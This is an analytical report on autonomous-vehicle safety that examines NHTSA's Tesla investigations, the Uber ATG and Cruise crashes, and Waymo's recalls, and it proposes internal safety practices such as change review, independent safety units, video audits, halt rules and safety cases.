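FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and wrote software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in such conditions. By March 2026 it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that the cameras' view was degraded or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

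Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA until 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection software. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

It is hard to see why Tesla's work on a fix had to wait for the report, although starting within a day suggests the company took the death seriously. Either Tesla knew about the crash in 2023 and lost seven months, or its system for alerting engineers to FSD failures missed a fatal crash.

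The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, and NHTSA estimates that it covers 3.2 million cars. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 sets of questions, which appear in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Three of them come closer to the company's internal decisions than anything the NTSB published:

- Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency wanted the emails, meeting notes and tests behind it.
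- In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any study of the effect on safety.
- NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asked whether each was accurate.

The radar document's title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in the sensor the company was removing, but the document might equally be an engineer's summary of an argument that colleagues then answered. Until its contents are public, outsiders cannot treat it as Tesla's equivalent of Robbie Miller's email at Uber. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, including the one about this document, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

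Tesla may have had a sensible reason to soften the alert, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. Uber ATG had a similar worry about false alarms when it delayed braking. The question is whether Tesla tested how the change would affect drivers' reactions before making it.

Musk's public statements are harder to defend. When an X user asked whether the latest version of FSD let him text while driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat pushed back out of reach of the steering wheel. Uber ATG banned phones even for its trained safety drivers, and Tesla's customers had no such training.

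### Other investigations, and the robotaxis

The largest of NHTSA's several other inquiries into Tesla began in October 2025, after reports of cars on FSD running red lights or turning into the wrong lane. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua story on Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

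| Subject | Opened | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | Questions sent May 2024 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Remote parking feature, "Actually Smart Summon" | Early 2025 | Closed April 2026 |
| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Questions sent October 2025 |
| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | Questions sent December 2025 |
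| Safety certification of the Cybercab | September 2026 | Audit opened |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | NHTSA considering a petition |

Some inquiries have gone against Tesla, but *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed the one into remote parking because it had found only low-speed incidents and judged Tesla's software changes sufficient.

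The last two rows concern a different kind of product, the robotaxi service Tesla launched in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that NHTSA asked how large the fleet was and how it worked, but that Tesla requested confidentiality and no public version of its answers is available. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service there. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the cars meet all applicable federal standards, and the agency opened an audit the same day to examine how far the certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply.

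The school-zone petition is based on three video clips, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The petition matters mainly because Tesla has answered most criticism of Autopilot and FSD by pointing to the driver's responsibility, and a Cybercab has no driver.

### Late and redacted crash reports

In August 2025, NHTSA began auditing Tesla's compliance with the Standing General Order (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although the order required it to report most of them within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

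That explanation is plausible, because many of the reports arrived in a single batch, as they would if Tesla had fixed a broken data feed. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists well over 100 late reports and suggests that the feed was not the only problem. Tesla had listed the source of some reports as an employee's verbal notification, a customer's request for data or the NTSB. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had publicly blamed on a drunk driver.

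One of the late reports concerns a crash that also appears in the visibility investigation. There too, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thought this could have led to under-reporting. Both inquiries therefore point to the same weakness: Tesla may often not have known which of its cars had crashed. Cruise, by contrast, had the facts within hours and left them out of its report. Tesla's failing is less dishonest, but a company can't learn much from its crashes if it can't reliably identify them.

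The public sees only part of the reports that do arrive. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths involving Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. That November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths, again from redacted records.

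Such a report can list the system as "engaged" even when it did not cause the crash. In 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas who hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Full narratives would sometimes clear Tesla. The company protects any secrets they contain by withholding them, but readers then have to guess what caused a crash.

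### What courts and California decided

The most important verdict so far came from a federal jury in Miami in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

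The jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), which draws on Electrek's reporting. Tesla had argued that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had admitted looking away. The jury evidently accepted much of this, since it placed most of the responsibility elsewhere, but it did not accept that a driver's carelessness cleared Tesla entirely.

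Tesla also told the plaintiffs that it could not find the car's record of the crash, but an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers called this a mistake and denied hiding anything. Given Tesla's later trouble with its crash reports, disorganisation is a believable explanation, though losing the record could also have helped Tesla in the case.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the company's total to about $172 million (author's arithmetic). The attorneys general argue that such large awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law, and neither argument depends on whether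 Autopilot's design was safe.

Huang's family also sued, and Tesla settled in April 2024, just before the trial. In a deposition for that case, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified that the company had staged a 2016 promotional video of a car apparently driving itself, using a route it had mapped in advance.

California's DMV accused Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as able to drive by themselves. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the names by not objecting for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, a copy of a Wired story. In December 2025 an administrative law judge found the marketing deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to comply, and in February 2026 it dropped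 the suspension because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

Tesla's reply concerned whether Tesla was being treated fairly and did not address whether buyers were misled. NHTSA had separately reached a similar view of the name in 2024, writing that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, while rival manufacturers generally use words such as "assist".

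### Do Tesla's safety figures compare like with like?

Tesla's main defence, apart from the driver's duty to pay attention, is that its systems save lives overall. If that were true, the deaths they prevent would outnumber those in the crashes above, though prevented deaths are harder to see, and restricting Autopilot could do harm.

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla published these figures:

| Type of driving | Miles per crash |
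|---|---|
| Tesla with Autopilot in use | 6.36 million |
| Tesla without Autopilot | 993,000 |
| US average | 702,000 |

The rows count different kinds of crashes, so they don't show that a Tesla on Autopilot is nine times safer than the average car. In its own crash rates, Tesla generally counts only crashes severe enough to fire an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, as NHTSA pointed out in its 2024 review. National statistics include many milder crashes. NHTSA found that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

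If the US average counts police-recorded crashes, and only 18 percent of those involve an air bag, the average car would have one air-bag crash in about 3.9 million miles. This rough correction would reduce Autopilot's advantage from ninefold to about 1.6 (author's arithmetic). It would also make Teslas without Autopilot look about four times worse than the average car, which is hard to believe. The two counts probably differ in other ways, and no simple adjustment will make them comparable.

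Comparing the two Tesla rows avoids that problem, but would make Autopilot look safer even if it had no effect on safety. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than towns, and they tend to take over when driving gets difficult.

Some crashes are also missing from Tesla's totals. A car reports its own crash only if it has a cellular connection and the impact has not damaged its antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's cars had never reported to the company. Senator Markey's office raised the same problem with FSD in a 2026 letter, arguing that the worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment that reports them. Crashes could be missing from both Tesla rows, which weakens the comparison with the national average more than the comparison between the two rows.

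None of this shows that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. A fair test would compare similar cars on similar roads, with the system on and off, and count every crash in the same way. Tesla has much of the data for such a test. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or a person was driving.

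## How much did competition contribute?

Competition probably contributed to Uber ATG's crash and to the speed of Cruise's expansion, but nobody has shown that it affected the design of Tesla's cars. People who blame competition are usually claiming that a company felt pressure, that the pressure changed particular decisions, and that those decisions hurt somebody.

| Company | Did it feel pressure? | Did pressure change its decisions? | Did those decisions cause harm? |
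|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Yes | Probably, on crew size and test mileage | Possibly; a second person might have prevented the crash |
| Cruise | Yes | Probably on expansion, plausibly on disclosure | Not shown for the pedestrian's injuries |
| Tesla | Probably, much of it from its own promises | Not shown | Weak driver monitoring did, whatever the reason for it |

### Uber ATG's 13 miles

Within a week of the Tempe crash, The New York Times published *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), which described 100 pages of internal Uber documents. It reported that the company was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles for its California tests in 2017, and Cruise more than 1,200.

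Waymo's figure is about 430 times Uber's (author's arithmetic), but the two don't measure the same thing. Uber's 13 miles was a target it was failing to meet, though Boing Boing (2018) and Cheddar presented it as the cars' actual performance. The target came from internal documents about Arizona, which did not require companies to report interventions. Waymo's and Cruise's figures came from their reports to California.

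Those reports left out most of the times a car stopped driving itself. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* quotes Google's report for 2016, in which the company listed 124 disengagements but said that "many thousands" of others a year were mostly routine. At the reported rate of 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles, Google's cars drove about 620,000 miles. If "many thousands" meant 5,000 to 10,000, they left autonomous mode about every 60 to 125 miles (author's arithmetic).

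Uber's internal counts seem to have been much broader. Morris (2017) reported that Uber's drivers took over every 0.8 miles in one week of March 2017, including for minor problems such as misread lane markings. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, Uber also encouraged drivers with passengers on board to take over before a sharp turn or hard braking. If both companies had counted the same way, Waymo's lead might have been fivefold or tenfold rather than 430-fold. Uber was still behind, and it was missing its own target.

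Uber was also short of time. The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash* reports that Uber aimed to open a driverless service to the public by the end of 2018. Matousek reports in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* that Uber had earlier given mid-2019 as the date. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit after he took over in August 2017. He planned to visit in April 2018 for a test ride, and the Arizona team wanted to complete it without human intervention.

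Reasonable evidence suggests that this pressure changed decisions. Matousek reports that around October 2017, Uber took steps to launch a service "as quickly as possible" and moved to one safety driver per car. Some employees warned managers that a driver working alone might lose track of the surroundings over a long shift. Uber replied that it had made the change slowly, and that the second employee's job had been to collect feedback rather than to keep the car safe.

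Uber's fleet had driven one million test miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the crash. The increase works out to roughly 80,000 miles a week (author's arithmetic), close to the 84,000 that Uber boasted of at the time. The NTSB recorded Uber's wish to run more cars as one reason for having a single driver in each car, but did not name competition as a cause of the crash.

However, competition did not force Uber to test with only one operator. Other companies wanted to win the same market, and Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019) notes that they put a second person in the car. Waymo was an exception, and by March 2018 it was testing some cars in a Phoenix suburb with no safety driver. This must have been uncomfortable for Uber's team nearby, whose cars couldn't average 13 miles between driver interventions.

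Much of the pressure also came from inside Uber. Its chief executive had thought about closing ATG, which gave the team reason to hurry even without a rival, although being years behind Waymo probably weakened the case for keeping it open. Uber's stated values encouraged speed too. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the eight "norms" that guided safety at ATG, which had no formal safety plan. They include "We make bold bets" and "a bias for action and accountability", and none of them mentions safety.

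Whether Uber's hurry contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death depends on which decision mattered most. The reporting on Uber's deadlines mostly concerns staffing and mileage. A second person in the car might have kept the driver's eyes on the road, and driving three times as far gave the cars more chances to hit somebody. But Uber gave engineering reasons for delaying hard braking and for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. The strongest argument that hurry contributed is that Uber resolved the conflict with Volvo's system within nine months once it had stopped testing on public roads, work that a company in less of a hurry might have done before testing there.

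### Cruise's race to expand

Cruise had 70 robotaxis on the road in San Francisco at the end of 2022. Its recall in November 2023 covered 950 automated driving systems, though some of those were in other cities.

A person who worked at Cruise told Mathews that the company had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. Its public target was $1 billion by 2025, nearly seven times as much (author's arithmetic). The same person said chief executive Kyle Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. Two people described a constant sense that GM was watching them, and one recalled a feeling that Cruise had to get its cars on the road and that Waymo's were better.

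GM had reason to be impatient. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years. After the crash, it cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. That cut was more than six times the revenue Cruise had hoped for in 2023 (author's arithmetic), so Cruise was spending far more than it could expect to earn soon.

GM wrote in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric" (quoted in the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise published). There is some evidence that safety limited expansion at first. A former employee told Mathews that after the 2022 launch, even small issues could lead Cruise to shrink or stop its fleet. But after the dragging in October 2023, Vogt kept the fleet running. Although these accounts come from different sources, they suggest that Cruise had become much less willing to stop.

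Cruise also had more to lose by then. It had charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022, and in August 2023 California let it offer paid rides across the city at all hours. The DMV's director was due to visit Cruise's offices the day after the crash to discuss a larger fleet. Describing the dragging that day could have put the expansion at risk. Quinn Emanuel makes a similar connection in explaining why executives were so preoccupied with bad press "at a time when Cruise was seeking to expand".

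That gives Cruise a motive for saying little, but doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. The firm did not list competition, but this is only weak evidence that competition played no part, because the firm was asked to examine Cruise's disclosures and not its safety processes, where the effects of competition would be easier to find.

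The connection between competition and the woman's injuries is even weaker. Her injuries became worse because the software misjudged where the car had hit her and because the map was wrong, and no public document ties either mistake to a deadline. Koopman guesses that Cruise let its cars pull over after a crash because of complaints about blocked traffic. If he is right, there is an indirect link, since Cruise needed the city's tolerance in order to expand. Cruise's silence afterward can't have caused her injuries, but it may have kept cars with the same flaw on the road for three more weeks.

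### Tesla's missed deadlines

Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, and the Full Self-Driving system in its customers' cars still needs constant supervision.

Musk set these deadlines himself, so they are evidence of ambition more than of pressure from rivals. Missing them counts slightly in Tesla's favour, because the company did not tell customers to stop supervising their cars just to keep a promise. But the ambition did influence Tesla's marketing, as the staged 2016 video shows.

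There is no public evidence that competition influenced the design of Tesla's cars. The decisions that most need explaining are the removal of radar and the choice of a softer alert for poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons for both, but Tesla's answers are not public. Cost, engineering judgement or a wish to launch sooner could each explain them.

Other carmakers sold driver assistance in the same market, and NHTSA found that their systems kept drivers more involved than Autopilot did, so competition can't fully explain Autopilot's weak monitoring. Tesla's business plan may explain more. Tesla sells customers a system that they must supervise and hopes to improve it until they no longer have to, so every restriction makes the product less attractive to buyers. Waymo calls this route a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo is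 a competitor defending its own approach, but it owns its cars, so it does not have to persuade drivers to buy an unfinished system.

### Waymo in the same market

Waymo competed with all three companies and has a better record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than comparable human drivers would have, and 95 percent fewer that cause serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles come from a system that no longer exists.

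The company has also had a difficult year with regulators:

| Date | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Recall of more than 3,000 vehicles |
| January 2026 | A car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica | NHTSA and NTSB investigations |
| May 2026 | Cars could slow for a flooded lane without stopping | Recall of 3,791 vehicles |
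| May and June 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | California restrictions, a national pause in freeway rides, and a recall |
| November 2026 | Cars entered construction zones again | California freeway ban, a second national pause, and another recall |
| November 2026 | Cars still passed school buses after the fix | NHTSA recall query |
| November 2026 | Cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Recall |

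BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the school-bus recall as Waymo's fourth in two years, so the problems began before 2026. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The repeated failures are the most worrying. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The construction-zone problem also recurred. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained in June that a car might enter such a zone at speed because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or failed to recognise the zone. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least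 13 incidents. Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July, and on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed stretch of US Route 101. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that construction workers and equipment were present in the zones Waymo's cars had entered.

Waymo seems to report its crashes promptly. According to NHTSA, the company told the agency about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. Cruise took a month to describe the dragging in writing, and Tesla reported a fatal crash seven months late.

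### Why has Waymo done better?

Waymo's head start explains its caution better than money alone does. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, one of the world's richest companies, but Cruise had GM's $10 billion and Tesla was not short of money either. Wakabayashi told Cheddar that Waymo had been testing since 2009, while Uber "didn't really start until about 2016". A company with a long lead can wait for another round of tests, so it is hard to separate Waymo's caution from its head start.

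Waymo's caution looks real. Mathews reports that Waymo drove 20 million miles with safety drivers before removing them. The removal probably refers to its public service, because Waymo tested cars without drivers in 2018. Robbie Miller's remark about how Waymo would have treated Uber's sidewalk incident also suggests that managers at the two companies reacted differently to the same kind of warning, though it is only one person's comparison.

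Unless Waymo's comparison with human drivers is badly wrong, its injury rate over 270 million miles is too low to be luck. However, luck may well explain why nobody was hurt in the construction zones. Waymo says its cars hit nothing and hurt nobody in the recent freeway incidents, but someone could have been standing in a closed lane when a car entered it at speed.

Waymo's record shows that a company could compete in this market without a disaster like Uber's or Cruise's, but it is only one company, and it was ahead for most of that time. The past year has been a harder test because Waymo has been growing much faster. Its fleet passed 2,000 vehicles in September 2025, and had grown by close to 90 percent by May (The Next Web, 2026) and more than doubled by November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) describes the expansion as part of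 a growing competition with Tesla and others. In late October, about two weeks before the freeway ban, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of service within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the new failures to this growth, because cars in more cities meet more situations that Waymo hasn't prepared them for. A larger fleet would have more incidents even if each car were as safe as before, so the number of recalls doesn't prove that standards have fallen. The return to freeways is stronger evidence, because Waymo chose when to resume and the same problem came back within about three months. Waymo may have hurried to stay ahead of Tesla, or tested the fix carefully and still misjudged it. Uber's internal documents helped outsiders distinguish between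 such explanations, but nothing comparable from Waymo has become public.

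## Which practices inside the companies would have caught the failures?

Before most of the failures at Uber ATG, Cruise and Tesla, someone inside the company had a warning. A practice such as a video check or an audit would have helped if it had brought that warning in time to someone with the power to act on it.

| Failure | Warning beforehand | Who held it | Who could have acted | Practice that would have connected them |
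|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) | The two systems clashed, so the car would lose one of them | Engineers at Uber ATG and Volvo | Head of Uber ATG | Formal review before anyone removes a safeguard |
| Uber cut its crews from two people to one | Staff feared that a lone driver would lose track of the road | Trainers and safety drivers | Head of operations | The same review, with approval from an independent safety unit |
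| Uber's safety driver looked at her phone | Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones, and cameras filmed the rest | Supervisors | Supervisors and the head of operations | Routine video checks, and an audit of whether they happen |
| Uber's software did not expect people to cross mid-block | Test cars kept meeting people who did | Safety drivers and trainers | Software managers | Safety case |
| Uber kept testing after Robbie Miller's email | The email itself | Seven executives and lawyers | The same seven | Power to halt testing that does not depend on those managers |
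| Cruise's car drove on with a woman underneath | None specific, though any such software can misjudge what it has hit | Perhaps the engineers who designed the response | Engineering leaders | Safety case |
| Cruise left the dragging out of two crash reports | An engineer described it at 3:45 a.m. | More than 100 employees, including one who approved the first report | The approvers and the chief legal officer | Review by an engineer and a lawyer, under one accountable executive |
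| Cruise kept its fleet running for three more weeks | Engineers asked whether to ground it | Chief executive and chief operating officer | The same two | Rules for halting, fixed in advance |
| Tesla did not answer the NTSB's 2017 recommendations | The recommendations, which followed a death | Tesla's management | Chief executive and board | Board tracking of outside recommendations |
| Tesla reported crashes months late | Customers, employees and the NTSB told Tesla of some of them | Whoever took those messages | Managers responsible for crash reports | Internal audit |

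This table makes the practices look more effective than they are, because it includes only warnings that came true. Managers at these companies must have received many others that came to nothing, and nobody has counted them. But hindsight distorts some rows less than others. Miller wrote his email before the Tempe crash, so it shows what a worried manager could see at the time, and a weekly video check works even if nobody suspects a problem.

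### Review before removing a safeguard

Under a formal change review, nobody may remove or weaken a safeguard until someone else has agreed in writing. The person who wants the change writes down which problems the safeguard catches, what will catch them afterwards, and how the company will find out if the replacement fails. A reviewer who gains nothing from the change then approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. Chemical engineers call this management of change, and US regulations have required it since 1992 at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals.

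Uber ATG would have had trouble saying what replaced Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's own software braked less hard than Volvo's system and did not brake when it could only make a crash less severe, so the replacement was largely the safety driver, who also had to replace the second person in the car.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. By March 2018, Uber had delayed hard braking, switched off automatic emergency braking and removed the second person from the car, leaving little except one driver's attention to prevent a software error from harming a pedestrian. The NTSB considered the loss of the second person "even more significant" because technical problems had already weakened the other defences. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers Involved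 in the Safety Management Systems*, report that many industries accept barriers of this kind as an effective way to prevent accidents and limit their consequences.

Uber had a respectable reason for each decision to remove a safeguard, and a reviewer who saw those decisions one at a time might have approved them all. A reviewer therefore needs a list of every safeguard still in place, as well as the case for removing one.

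Such a review risks becoming a rubber stamp. Uber's head of operations was also its safety manager, so the same person might have both requested the change and reviewed it. A competent reviewer with real authority would probably have insisted on keeping two people in any car whose automatic emergency braking was off, or on limiting those cars to 25 mph, as Uber did with its whole fleet after the crash. Either measure would have allowed the programme to continue.

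### A safety unit that can refuse

Auditors often describe this separation of duties as three lines of defence. The people who run the work manage its risks daily. A separate safety or risk unit sets standards and challenges how those people manage the risks. Internal audit, which is independent of both, checks whether the controls work and reports to the board.

Uber ATG had no separate safety unit until after the crash. It then hired outside reviewers, who recommended that it bring in people who knew how to build a safety management system (SMS) and appoint senior managers for operational safety and for training.

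A safety unit outside development hears about problems later and understands the software less well than one inside it, and developers may come to treat it as an obstacle. The company may also refer concerns to the unit instead of acting on them. The unit is worth having only if developers cannot proceed without its approval and it can report to the board without going through the head of development.

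Cruise had safety staff, but on the day after the crash they lacked the authority to ground the fleet. They could raise the question, but the chief executive and chief operating officer made the decision.

### Video checks and internal audit

Uber ATG already had the equipment to catch a distracted safety driver. According to the NTSB, Rafaela Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds straight earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, on the same stretch of road where it happened. A supervisor could have spotted that on video without special expertise.

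Weekly checks might have caught her before the crash, depending on how often she used her phone on earlier shifts, which nobody recorded. She had worked alone for about 20 weeks. If each weekly check had a one-in-ten chance of revealing phone use, 20 checks would have had an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once. If each check had only a one-in-50 chance, the overall chance falls to 33 percent (author's arithmetic).

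Those odds leave out most of the benefit. Drivers who know that somebody will watch ten minutes of their week are likely to behave differently all week. Managers would also have learned how common the problem was. Even if only one check in 50 found a violation, checking each of Tempe's 254 drivers weekly would have found about five violations a week (author's arithmetic), compared with the 18 Uber caught in eleven months.

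The reviewers Uber hired recommended periodic, unannounced checks of the driver video. Some supervisors had worried that drivers would feel spied on, a reasonable worry, particularly since Uber dismissed people for what the video showed. The NTSB suggested using the recordings to coach drivers against automation complacency as well as to catch violations. Drivers would have less reason to resent a check that led to a conversation or a shorter shift.

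An internal auditor would have asked for a log of the checks to see whether they were happening at all. Uber could not have produced a proper one, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. An auditor who pulled Vasquez's personnel file would also have seen that she had never taken the required drug tests. The board would have learned from either discovery that managers were not enforcing their own safety rules, and nobody would have had to predict a crash.

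The weak point of audits is their timing, since audit departments commonly visit a unit once a year or less. Uber had used lone drivers for only about five months when Herzberg died, so an audit might well have come too late. Audits therefore can't replace weekly checks by supervisors.

An audit is a better match for Tesla's late crash reports. An auditor would have taken a sample of crashes that Tesla had heard about from lawsuits, customers or the police, and checked each one against the company's reports to NHTSA. Because well over 100 reports were late, a modest sample would probably have exposed the problem, whether the cause was a broken data feed or something else. The auditor would not have needed to understand the cars' software to do this.

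### Authority to halt testing

According to Robbie Miller, Uber's fleet damaged a car nearly every other day in February 2018, and testing continued. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard, even if nobody is reckless. Each new dent at Uber looked much like earlier ones that had led to nothing worse.

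A company can list the events that will halt testing, such as a car driving along a sidewalk, before its staff get used to them. It also names someone outside the test team who must agree before testing restarts. When one of these events happens, the manager in charge does not have to decide whether it is serious enough to halt testing.

Another remedy is to let the people closest to the cars stop them. The system for reporting concerns that Uber ATG introduced after the crash was an improvement, but employees could only request a halt, and managers could refuse. Under Miller's version, anyone on the project could ground the fleet. This protects against managers who do not reply to emails, provided that nobody punishes the person who grounds the fleet.

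The practical objection to stopping the fleet is that testing would never get going. Miller also proposed a stop after every accident. At the rate he reported, Uber would have had to stop about every second day, which could mean either that the rule was unworkable or that the fleet was not ready for public roads. A graded rule avoids most of this difficulty. A driver can take one car off the road, the safety unit can close a route, and only a listed event grounds the whole fleet.

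In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, the DMV limited the number of cars the company could run, Koopman writes. About six weeks later, after the dragging, Cruise decided against a voluntary halt, citing its overall driving record. A good overall record was a weak reason to keep going, because the dragging had exposed a flaw that every car in the fleet shared.

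If Cruise had already had a rule to stop the fleet whenever a car moved with a person underneath it, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, would not have had to judge whether the crash was an "edge case". Regulators would also have wanted to know why hundreds of robotaxis were off the streets, which would have made it very hard for Cruise to leave the dragging out of its account. The board would have had to hold the power to waive the rule, because Vogt could have overridden a rule that he controlled.

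### Safety cases and the "insane hypothetical"

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Britain adopted the idea for offshore oil after the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. According to *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, the official inquiry recommended requiring operators of offshore installations to have a safety case accepted by the authorities.

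The best-known standard for automated vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020, two years after the Tempe crash. It lists hazards and common mistakes that a developer must address in its safety argument, and requires an independent assessor to examine that argument. It sets no pass mark for a car's driving. Koopman was one of its main authors, so he has a stake in the approach. The standard is voluntary. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it applies most directly to Cruise, although Uber and Tesla could have used the same method.

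For Cruise, one claim might have been that the car will not drive off after a collision if somebody could be underneath it. That claim would have depended on the assumption that the software would correctly identify which side of the car had struck the person. An assessor would then have asked what the car would do if the software was wrong. In Cruise's design, the car could drive up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop.

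This line of questioning also answers the strongest objection, that the crash was foreseeable only in hindsight. An assessor did not have to imagine the exact crash, only to ask what happens when the car hits a person and then loses track of where that person is. The fix could have been as simple as making the car wait for a remote operator. According to Koopman, staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" in Cruise's first analysis of the crash. They had a point about the exact sequence, which involved a hit-and-run driver, a raised leg and a mislabelled map, but Koopman replies that a pedestrian thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable.

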